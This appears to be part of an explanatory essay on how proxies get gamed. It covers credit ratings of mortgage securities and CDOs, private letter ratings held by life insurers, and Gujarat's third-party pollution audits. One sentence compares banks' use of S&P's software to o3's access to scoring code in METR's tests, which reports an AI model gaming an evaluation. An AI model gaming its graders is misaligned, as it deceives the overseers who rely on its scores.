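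Coval and colleagues use two $1 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, to show how a senior tranche's risk depends on whether loans default together. The junior tranche fails if either borrower defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent chance of failing. If the two borrowers always default together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for a single loan.

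Most real cases lie in between. If p is each loan's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the chance that both loans default is p² + ρp(1 − p), which here equals 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The last column of the table shows the grade that would match the senior tranche's risk, based on the ten-year default rates that Fitch assumed for corporate bonds.

| Correlation ρ | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails | Matching grade for senior tranche |
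|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | AA-minus |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% | A-minus |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% | BBB-plus |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | BBB-minus |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | BB-plus (junk) |

The two failure rates always add up to 20 percent, because tranching moves risk between investors without removing any. The senior tranche's grade depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst who assumes independence when the true correlation is 0.2 overrates the senior tranche by four notches.

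If a third loan is added and defaults are independent, the most senior tranche fails only 0.1 percent of the time, which is low enough for a AAA rating. But larger pools also magnify errors in the estimated chance of default. If each loan's true chance of default is 20 percent instead of 10, the senior tranche is four times as risky as estimated in the two-loan pool and eight times as risky in the three-loan pool.

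Banks then repeated the process with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into tranches. Many CDOs held tranches of earlier mortgage pools. Coval and colleagues simulated both stages, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and the correlation within a pool was 0.2. In each pool, the top 88 percent earned AAA and the middle tranche earned BBB-minus. When they combined the 40 middle tranches into a new CDO, its middle tranche earned AAA. Raising the bonds' default probability to 7.5 percent left the original senior tranches at AAA but cut the new CDO's middle tranche to BBB-minus. At 10 percent, the original senior tranches fell to A-plus, while the new CDO's middle tranche lost half its expected payoff and fell below the lowest rating.

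### Designing securities to the agencies' models

An agency rated a CDO in two steps. In S&P's version, as Benmelech and Dlugosz describe it, a computer model first simulated defaults in the pool from past default rates for each grade. It also used simple assumptions about correlation, which were 0.15 between companies in the same industry and 0.05 between companies in different industries. The model produced a level of defaults that the pool was very unlikely to exceed. For a AAA rating on a typical pool of corporate loans, that level was 41 percent of the assets, and the chance of exceeding it was about 0.14 percent. The bank then ran its own cash-flow simulations to show that the tranche would still pay in full at that level. The grade therefore depended on an estimate of a very rare event, for which past data are scarcest.

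Banks could run the first step themselves because S&P distributed its software for free. One output, "excess collateral", showed what percentage of the assets a bank could remove while keeping just enough to support a given grade. A bank could adjust a security's design until it barely earned the grade. This is gaming in the sense of the school example, since it gets the grade at the lowest cost without making the security safer. The banks' access to the software also resembles o3's access to the scoring code in METR's tests, except that S&P supplied its software on purpose.

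The resulting securities looked alike. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 531 CDOs of corporate loans from 2000 to 2007, and 63 percent of them used one of four combinations of rated tranches. About 71 percent of the CDOs' value was rated AAA, although the average loan in the pools was rated B-plus, which is junk. The choice of structure had no visible relation to the quality of the loans. This uniformity suggests that banks chose the rating they wanted and then designed the securities to get it. It doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, since investors may prefer familiar designs, and these corporate-loan CDOs had suffered much less than mortgage ones by early 2009.

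### Adjustments beyond the model

Agencies also departed from their own models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the main model at one of the three agencies. The agency frequently made the AAA portion larger than the model supported. In an earlier draft (Griffin and Tang 2009), the model supported an average AAA portion of 63.4 percent, and the agency granted 75.5 percent. In the fifth of deals with the least model-supported AAA, the model supported 42.6 percent and the agency added 26.8 points. In the fifth with the most, the average adjustment was close to zero. Weak pools therefore ended up with AAA portions almost as large as those of stronger pools.

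The agencies openly said their committees used judgement as well as models. Good judgement would have raised the grades of deals with real strengths that the model missed, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance. In the draft, these factors explained almost none of the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency had also loosened its test, and before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its published standard for AA. After allowing for the adjustments and the looser test, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

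### Standards during the boom

The best evidence on the mortgage pools themselves comes from *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010), which covers 3,144 deals issued between 2001 and 2007. These deals contained 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90 percent of the market in subprime and Alt-A mortgages. Subprime loans went to people with poor credit records, and Alt-A loans to people with better records, many of whom provided little proof of income. The cushion, the share of a deal that absorbs losses before the AAA tranches do, averaged 17.6 percent in subprime deals.

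A pool of riskier loans needs a larger cushion. Researchers estimated how large by predicting defaults in each pool with a simple statistical model, using only data available when the agencies rated it. From 2001 to 2004, cushions grew even after adjusting for risk. From early 2005 to mid-2007, the loans became much riskier while the cushions stayed about the same size, so the risk-adjusted cushion shrank by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and 3 points in Alt-A deals.

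The ratings still contained information, because riskier pools usually had larger cushions. But investors seem to have given the ratings too much weight, a sign of proxy capture among buyers as well as sellers. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) presents preliminary evidence that prices followed differences in ratings more closely than was justified by how well those differences predicted default.

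### Downgrades and losses

The agencies reversed themselves in 2007 and 2008. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P downgraded or put on watch for a downgrade more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs in one day in January 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. According to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, the commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four members dissented from the report.

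Losses on AAA mortgage securities were much smaller than the downgrades suggest, as a downgrade is a change of opinion and not a loss. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* reports average losses of 2.3 percent up to 2013, with subprime AAA securities doing particularly well. The paper describes the misrating of AAA securities as "modest" and challenges the view that it was a major cause of the crisis.

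This finding seriously corrects the popular account, but the ratings may still have been substantially wrong. Fitch assumed that 0.19 percent of AAA corporate bonds would default within ten years, so the expected loss would be at most 0.19 percent even if investors lost everything in each default. The actual average loss on AAA mortgage securities was about twelve times that, although losses in a severe housing crash would be expected to exceed the average. The losses were still low, which fits the simulation by Coval and colleagues, in which the senior tranches of original pools withstood errors that ruined CDOs made from lower tranches. By July 2009, according to Griffin and Tang's draft, the agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of AAA tranches in CDOs of mortgage and similar securities. The case for serious misrating is therefore much stronger for these CDOs than for the underlying mortgage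 pools.

### Honest error about house prices

The agencies blamed a fall in house prices that almost nobody had foreseen, and their forecasts were badly wrong. Coval and colleagues reproduce an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff explained that their model relied on house prices rising by a few percent a year, and that if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period, the models "would break down completely" and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. A national fall in prices makes each mortgage more likely to default and makes defaults more likely to happen together, so one bad forecast causes errors in both the default risk and the correlation used to rate a tranche. Investment banks apparently shared some of the agencies' confidence, since they still held hundreds of billions of dollars of low-quality assets when the market collapsed.

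Honest error explains the direction of the rating errors less well. Random mistakes would lower grades about as often as they raised them, but 84 percent of the adjustments in Griffin and Tang's draft were upward. Shared optimism about house prices could bias the model, but the agency made these adjustments after running it. Griffin and Tang also find that most new CDOs met the published AAA standard from about April 2007, while the agency kept applying a looser standard to older deals. It is hard to see how both standards could have reflected the agency's best estimate of the same risk.

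Ashcraft and colleagues used only earlier data in their default model, so hindsight doesn't explain the falling standards either. They also found that deals with many low-documentation loans, where lenders accepted a borrower's own word about income, did worse than their ratings implied, even in years that the crisis barely touched. Frank Raiter, a former head of residential mortgage ratings at S&P, testified that the company repeatedly delayed an updated model in 2004 and 2005. Raiter thought the new model would have required much larger cushions for the riskiest deals and made them unprofitable.

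### Fees, shopping and competition

The issuer-pays model gave agencies a reason to rate securities too high. From 2002 to 2007, the three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion to more than $6 billion, mostly from complex products, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. But agencies had charged issuers since the 1970s, so the payment model alone cannot explain why standards fell in 2005.

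The value of the business at stake had changed. By 2006 structured products, such as tranches of loan pools, brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue, compared with 32 percent for corporate bonds. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro describe the resulting temptation in a model published in 2012, which Ashcraft and colleagues summarise from a draft. An agency knows something about a security's quality and can report it truthfully or exaggerate. In simplified form, exaggerating pays if

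F > q × R,

where F is the extra fee income, q is the chance of detection and R is the future profit that a damaged reputation would cost. In a boom there are more fees to win, and few defaults to expose a bad rating. The decline from 2005 to mid-2007 did coincide with the peak in new deals, as this model predicts. Ashcraft and colleagues find it less clear that such models can explain why standards tightened between 2001 and 2004.

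If fees influenced ratings, the largest issuers should have received the most generous ones, and investors seem to have suspected that they did. According to HousingWire's *NBER charges ratings agencies playing favorites*, yield spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for risk, were about 10 percent higher on large issuers' tranches than on similarly rated tranches from small issuers during the boom. The article reports on *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* by He, Qian and Strahan (2011).

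Ratings can also be inflated even when every agency is honest. In a 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, issuers ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the ones they like, which is called ratings shopping. If each agency's rating is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one notch, an issuer that publishes the better of two ratings gains 0.56 of a notch on average, and one that publishes the best of three gains 0.85. This is the regressional failure from the school prize example, and it works like best-of-n sampling, except that the issuer selects a score instead of a response. Inflation generally grows with complexity, because agencies disagree more about complex securities. The poor results of low-documentation deals are consistent with that prediction.

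Pure shopping implies that a security with only one rating should do worse than a security with two, since the missing grade was probably low. Ashcraft and colleagues found unexpectedly poor results among subprime deals with a single rating, but at least two agencies had rated the senior tranches of more than 99 percent of the deals they studied. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang tested the prediction on CDOs and found the opposite. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one of them.

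"Rating Shopping or Catering?" supports a different account, which it calls catering. When a competitor made more lenient assumptions about a deal, an agency tended to raise its own rating above what its model produced. The issuer then had no bad grade to hide, because the agency had already raised the rating under the threat of losing the deal. A second rating was also a poor independent check, because both agencies needed the same customer's fee.

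More competition may make ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in a 2011 study that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch entered the market against Moody's and S&P. The study covered ordinary corporate bonds, so it does not show how much competition contributed to the mortgage failures. But it suggests that competition can lower rating quality even when the product is simple and there is no housing boom. On the whole, the agencies' mistake about house prices best explains the scale of the downgrades, and competition for fees best explains why an agency would override its own model, usually in the issuer's favour.

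### Penalties after the crisis

S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and a group of states over its pre-crisis ratings. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay almost $864 million. The two settlements total about $2.2 billion, which is less than the increase in the three agencies' annual revenue between 2002 and 2007. The penalties came eight to ten years after the ratings, so anyone deciding whether to inflate ratings in a future boom might give such penalties little weight.

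In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform that made it easier to penalise agencies for inaccurate ratings. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that corporate bond ratings were lower after the act, but found no evidence that they were more accurate. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), which covers the study, reports that the agencies issued nearly twice as many false warnings. It also reports that stock and bond prices fell only about half as much as before when an agency announced a downgrade, so investors apparently learned less from each one.

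Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that the agencies had become more protective of their reputations. An agency that fears blame for optimism can protect itself by giving low grades, whether or not the borrower is weak. The penalty replaced one distortion with another because it punished visible leniency more than inaccuracy. The law's own effect is hard to isolate, since the period before the act includes the crisis. The result also may not apply to mortgage securities. *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) finds that the act's effect on how informative ratings were for investors depended on the complexity of the asset.

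### Attempts to change who chooses and who relies on ratings

Other reforms aimed at the issuer's power to choose its rating agency. Since 2010 an SEC rule has required issuers of structured products to give rival agencies the same information as the agency they hire, so that a rival can publish an unsolicited rating. The rule did little to loosen issuers' control, at least in its early years. A rival has little reason to rate a complex deal if nobody will pay for it. In November 2014 Inside Mortgage Finance reported that an analysis by Morningstar Credit Ratings, a smaller competitor, had found that issuers still tightly controlled the selection of agencies. Morningstar had a commercial interest in the complaint, but it also said that agencies had not so far lowered their standards.

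The Senate voted in May 2010 for a more direct remedy, a board under the SEC that would choose which agency rated each structured deal. Issuers would still have paid for ratings, but an agency could no longer have expected leniency to bring it more business. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first, and the SEC never created the board, so its effect on ratings is unknown. An experiment in Gujarat did test random assignment, but with pollution auditors.

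Dodd-Frank also told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, which reduced the value of a high grade apart from the information it carried. *The Game Changer*, a study of corporate bonds, finds that companies near the line between investment grade and junk became less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about which side of the line a company belonged on, the third rating also affected the company's borrowing costs much less than before. Both changes would be expected if companies had been buying the third rating partly to satisfy the rules.

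After the change, private investors could keep their own minimum ratings for the bonds they bought. In a 2007 survey that Benmelech and Dlugosz cite, 75 percent of pension plan sponsors and investment managers had such minimums. State insurance regulators also continued to use ratings in their capital rules, including private ratings that life insurers do not publish.

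## Private credit ratings held by life insurers

American life insurers hold almost half a trillion dollars of bonds with ratings that the public cannot see. A life insurer collects premiums now and may owe payments decades later, so it invests mainly in bonds. If too many of them default, it may be unable to pay its policyholders, so state regulators require it to hold more capital for riskier bonds. They use public or private ratings to measure that risk. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint organisation, coordinates the rules.

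### How a rating sets the capital charge

The capital charge on a bond is its value multiplied by a percentage that depends on its rating. For most rated bonds, the NAIC's system automatically translates the rating agency's grade into a regulatory category, so nobody at the NAIC examines the bond. According to an NAIC issue brief, an agency has needed only federal registration for its grades to be used this way.

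Until 2021 there were six categories, and the broadest ran from AAA to A-minus. An insurer could buy the riskiest bonds in a category and earn more interest without holding more capital. Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina showed in 2015 that insurers did so. The NAIC replaced the six categories with 20, effective at the end of 2021. The table shows the capital charge on a $100 million bond before adjustment for diversification. Its figures come from Drexler and Polacek's *Market Knows Best* (2026), Gschossmann, Li and colleagues' *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (2026), and, for the current BBB charge, The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

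| Rating | Charge before 2021 | Charge since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A-minus | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB-plus | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB-minus | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Suppose one agency would rate the bond BB-minus and another BB-plus. The insurer gained nothing from the better grade under the old rules, but under the new ones it cuts the charge from $6.02 million to $3.15 million, which frees $2.87 million.

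The reform reduced the reward for some upgrades, such as moving from BB-plus to BBB, which now saves about $1.65 million instead of $3.2 million. But it also replaced a scale that had a few large steps with one that offers some reward for almost every notch, so a slightly generous rating now saves money on far more bonds.

### Ratings outside public view

A private letter rating is one that an agency discloses only to the client who pays for it or to a small group of investors. It carries the same capital charge as a public rating. Many of these ratings cover private placements, bonds that a company sells directly to a few investors. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, and a public rating has little commercial use when a bond has only a few holders. But Gschossmann and colleagues find that nearly a fifth of privately rated bonds, by value, are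 not private placements.

Smaller agencies issue most of these ratings, mainly Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones. Institutional Investor cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in each of those years.

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, report that life insurers' privately rated holdings grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025. That was 8 percent of the assets in their general accounts, which back their promises to policyholders. To test whether insurers wanted confidentiality or lower capital charges, Drexler and Polacek compared insurers whose charges the reform raised by different amounts. A rise in capital charges gives an insurer no added reason to want confidentiality.

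Drexler and Polacek applied the old and new charges to the bonds each insurer held at the end of 2017 and took the difference. Large insurers facing bigger increases held more privately rated bonds as early as 2018. The effect peaked in 2021, when each extra percentage point of increase in an insurer's average charge was associated with holding about 11 percentage points more of its assets in such bonds. The average charge rose by only 0.37 points in the most affected tenth of large insurers and 0.17 points in the least affected tenth, which implies a gap of about 2 percentage points in the share of assets held in privately rated bonds. The effect had disappeared by 2025.

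Gschossmann and colleagues also find that the more exposed insurers shifted towards private ratings, especially if they had little spare capital, but they disagree with Drexler and Polacek about the timing. Drexler and Polacek write that insurers knew the final charges in 2017. Gschossmann and colleagues write that Moody's Analytics recommended the new charges only in February 2021 and that the NAIC adopted them that summer. They find no shift before the reform, and an effect that was still growing at the end of 2024. However, their test goes back only to late 2020, so it cannot rule out an earlier response.

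The reform probably explains only a small part of the growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 it had added $33.3 billion to demand for privately placed, privately rated debt, equal to about 8 percent of all privately rated bonds held by insurers. Ownership also seems to matter. In Drexler and Polacek's data, insurers owned by private equity firms held 4 to 6 percentage points more of their assets in privately rated bonds than otherwise similar insurers.

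### Separating default risk from illiquidity

Privately rated bonds pay more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. After adjusting for maturity, seniority and other features, Drexler and Polacek put the gap at 1.26 percentage points. On a $100 million bond, that is an extra $1.26 million a year for the same capital charge. The gap is roughly the difference in interest between publicly rated A-minus and BBB-minus bonds, which are three notches apart. It ranges from 2.22 percentage points for publicly issued corporate bonds to 0.59 for private placements, the largest group.

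Investors want extra interest for holding a bond that is hard to sell, but a credit rating is meant to predict only default, so higher interest does not prove that a rating is inflated. *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) argues that the extra yield on private credit is largely compensation for being hard to sell, and that insurers are well placed to earn it because they usually hold bonds to maturity and are less exposed than banks to sudden withdrawals.

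Drexler and Polacek therefore measured the two risks separately. To measure default risk, they counted how many of the bonds that insurers bought from 2020 to 2024 had fallen into the NAIC's lowest category by 2025.

| Grade at purchase | Private: defaults | Private: yearly rate | Public: defaults | Public: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 34 | 0.43% | 53 | 0.09% |
| Junk | 30 | 0.80% | 119 | 0.87% |

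After adjusting for the bonds' other features, they found that a privately rated bond was 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than a publicly rated one with the same grade. They equate this to about one notch, because in past data 0.51 percent of BBB bonds and 1.17 percent of BBB-minus bonds defaulted within three years. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among safer bonds the gap was 1.3 points, which they equate to three notches. They call this the result for investment-grade bonds, but they divided the sample at BBB-plus, so the riskier half, where they found no gap, included some investment-grade bonds. Only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted, so a few more or fewer defaults could change these estimates considerably.

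To assess illiquidity, they measured how much a bond's price fell as insurers sold a larger share of the issue to other buyers. They controlled for the bond's latest rating and any write-down, so that they would not mistake a fall in credit quality for a lack of buyers. Selling insurers' entire holdings of an issue widened the yield spread by 36 basis points more if the bond had a private rating. The spread was another 11 basis points wider for privately rated bonds at any size of sale, although that difference could be due to chance.

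The two parts of the illiquidity estimate add up to 47 basis points. One notch of default risk, from BBB to BBB-minus, adds about 57. By this rough estimate, the two risks explain 104 points of the 126-basis-point gap, in nearly equal shares. The illiquidity premium that ICLE describes is therefore real, but it leaves much of the gap unexplained. Private ratings may also cause some of the illiquidity, since potential buyers have less reason to trust a grade they cannot examine.

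Market prices predicted default better than private ratings did. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same spread, those with private ratings no longer defaulted noticeably more often. Investors in the mortgage boom seem to have trusted ratings too much, but buyers of privately rated bonds apparently recognised the extra risk and were paid for it, while capital requirements were based on the rating.

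### Comparisons within one company, and write-downs

Companies with private ratings may also differ from other companies in ways that the data do not capture. To address this, Gschossmann and colleagues compare bonds from the same company in the same year. The privately rated bond had a capital charge 1.94 percentage points lower on average. The yields did not differ significantly, which suggests that investors saw similar risk in both bonds.

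That is good evidence of leniency, but the average is hard to apply to the whole market. Charges rise steeply near the bottom of the scale, so a few junk bonds could account for much of the average. Gschossmann and colleagues nevertheless extend their results to all privately rated bonds and estimate that insurers save more than $7 billion in charges on bonds. They also calculate that about half of the apparent fall in portfolio risk after the reform disappears after adjusting for inflated ratings.

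A third study, *Rating Without Market Discipline*, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, examined write-downs, which insurers record when they no longer expect to recover a bond's full cost. According to The Royal Gazette, the study found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be written down as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, a difference equivalent to two or three rating notches. Yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. Losses were below 1 percent for both groups, in fairly good years for the economy. The researchers estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance.

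In a reply that KBRA published in June 2026, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that a write-down is an accounting judgement, not a default, and that the study counts a tiny write-down the same as a huge one. The data also do not identify which agency rated each bond, so they cannot show whether all agencies are lenient or only some. Finally, the capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches, although the strongest results come from junk bonds, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. Morningstar called the study's conclusions "severely flawed" and also complained that the study lumps the agencies together.

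KBRA sells these ratings, but several of its objections are sound. The Chicago Fed paper, published three months later, partly answers the first objection because it finds a gap in defaults as well. It also makes the last objection harder to resolve, because it finds the excess defaults among safer bonds, while the Columbia results are strongest among junk bonds. Both studies find that private ratings are too high on average, but there are too few defaults for either to show reliably where on the rating scale the problem lies.

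Cox and colleagues also point out that the extra capital is small, about half a percent of what the industry already has. That is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but less so for the insurers with the largest exposures. Six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds, by value, in 2024, according to Gschossmann and colleagues.

NAIC staff had earlier made a more direct comparison, using 109 securities that they had graded themselves and that later received private ratings. They found that the private ratings were three notches higher on average. The NAIC published the result in 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025 after objections from the industry. It said the report needed more editorial work, and by June 2026 it had not published a new version.

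The comparison shows that the raters disagree, and the staff may have been too strict. Insurers might also have sought private ratings mainly where the staff's grade had disappointed them, but such ratings shopping alone would be unlikely to produce so large a gap. If both raters are right on average, with random errors of one notch, and insurers keep only the private ratings that come out higher, the average gap is about 1.1 notches. An average gap of three notches would require errors of more than two and a half notches by each rater.

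### When the investor pays

Charging investors is a possible remedy for the problem with the issuer-pays model. Drexler and Polacek cite earlier research in which investor-paid ratings were more cautious than issuer-paid ones. An investor deciding what to buy wants to know the risk, so an agency that understates it is of little use.

According to Drexler and Polacek, private letter ratings are too high even though insurers pay for them. An insurer can judge a bond's risk from the bond's price and its own analysis. It needs the rating for the regulator, and a higher grade serves that purpose better. The regulator relies on the rating but does not choose or pay the agency. Policyholders, who would suffer if the insurer failed, also have no part in the transaction. Having investors pay should therefore improve ratings only if those investors benefit from accuracy. However, the evidence does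 not isolate the effect of who pays, because KBRA's general disclosures list issuers and underwriters among the parties that pay for its ratings.

### The power to overrule a rating

The NAIC began by asking for more information. From the end of 2019, insurers had to show proof of each new private rating, and from 2022 they also had to submit the agency's report explaining it. A bond without a report can receive a charge of 23.8 percent, or $23.8 million on the $100 million bond. Drexler and Polacek suggest that this requirement helped end the reform's effect on the use of private ratings.

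In November 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure that lets its staff challenge an individual rating, with a planned start on January 1, 2026. Sources disagree about whether it started on time. Private Debt Investor's *NAIC eyes new framework for regulatory credit ratings* gives January 1 as the effective date, as do Drexler and Polacek, while KBRA's *Private Credit*, a research note from June 2026, describes the start as delayed. The best evidence is the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026), which records that the procedure had to wait for new technology and that its basic functions were "now operational". So the procedure was probably formally in effect in January, but staff could not use it until later in the year. If it influenced insurers in 2025, it must have been because they expected it.

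Staff reviewing a rating can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds, their own analysis and the bond's yield. Yield is a promising independent check because spreads predicted default well in the Chicago Fed study. But yield also reflects illiquidity, so a simple comparison would make some accurate ratings look inflated. According to Chabaniuk, in *Danielle DiMartino Booth*, staff can challenge a private rating only if it is three notches above what they consider appropriate. If that is right, staff could not challenge much of the inflation that researchers have estimated, which ranges from one to three notches.

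The NAIC is also writing standards for the agencies themselves, and might eventually bar those with persistent problems. It asked for comments on a first draft in May 2026 and ordered a revision in August. Fitch wants the NAIC to judge each agency by how often its rated bonds have defaulted, as British and European bank supervisors do, and opposes using market prices. KBRA wants the NAIC to examine agencies' internal controls instead of pushing their opinions closer together. Agencies cannot easily influence the result of a test based on defaults, but defaults are so rare that a lenient agency could operate for years before the evidence became clear.

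Regulators have given up a plan to measure risk themselves in one large market, collateralised loan obligations, which are pools of company loans divided into tranches. In 2023 the NAIC decided that its staff would model these securities instead of relying on agency ratings, but it postponed the change several times. In 2026, after a study by the American Academy of Actuaries, it moved to keep using the ratings and adopted new capital charges, which apply from the end of the year. These include an extra charge for some thin, low-rated tranches, which a modest rise in losses can wipe out.

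### Proposals in autumn 2026

Political pressure grew in September, after two life insurers under federal investigation disclosed that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated. The disclosure concerned ties to borrowers, not inflated ratings, but it raised doubts about how closely states were watching private investments. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NAIC to explain its supervision. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC cited its new power to challenge private ratings and rejected the idea that insurers needed stronger federal rules.

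The NAIC's plans that month included new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026). In October, life insurers opposed a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026).

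Another way for insurers to obtain a favourable capital charge is the rated note feeder, a company that invests in a private credit fund and sells rated notes to insurers. The insurer then holds a rated bond instead of a share in the fund. Moody's has warned that these structures use capital efficiently but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

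Marc Rowan, the chief executive of Apollo, an investment firm with its own insurance business, warned in September that states could also be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers.

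## Pollution tests in Gujarat and at Volkswagen

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB). The regulator used these readings as a proxy for its goal of cleaner air and rivers.

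The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists several of its safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

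A plant could shop around for a favourable auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required readings. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the GPCB did not follow up on them.

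### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary rules reported that 73 percent of plants were at 75 to 100 percent of that limit and only 7 percent were above it. This clustering could occur without cheating if plants cut their pollution just enough to comply, or if the government chose a limit that most plants could narrowly meet.

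Duflo and colleagues sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. Only 19 percent of plants were in the band just below the limit, and 59 percent were above it. The auditors had therefore falsified their readings, often by making them up.

The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the false reports hid the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest. Measuring a clean plant properly cost money, and an invented figure slightly below the limit satisfied the regulator just as well.

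### New rules for half the plants

In 2009 the researchers and the GPCB began a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from the colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit.

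In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the engineers' reading by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, which let them average errors across pollutants. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. An auditor who fell from the top group to the bottom lost 17,500 rupees per audit, more than the cheapest audits cost on the open market.

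The table compares auditors' and engineers' readings from late in the second year, for all pollutants combined. The percentages are approximate and follow from the regression estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: engineers | New rules: auditors | New rules: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
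| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old rules, auditors overstated the compliance rate by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut the overstatement to about 5 points. Auditors still reported about twice as many readings just below the limit as the engineers did, so some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. Auditors were responding to the terms of each job, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. This difference within firms also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest simply because they had more money or knew that researchers were watching them.

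### The effect on pollution

The new rules reduced pollution as well as making the reports more accurate. When the researchers measured emissions in both groups about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that supported the trial, puts the overall cut at 28 percent, but Duflo and colleagues report it only in standard deviations.

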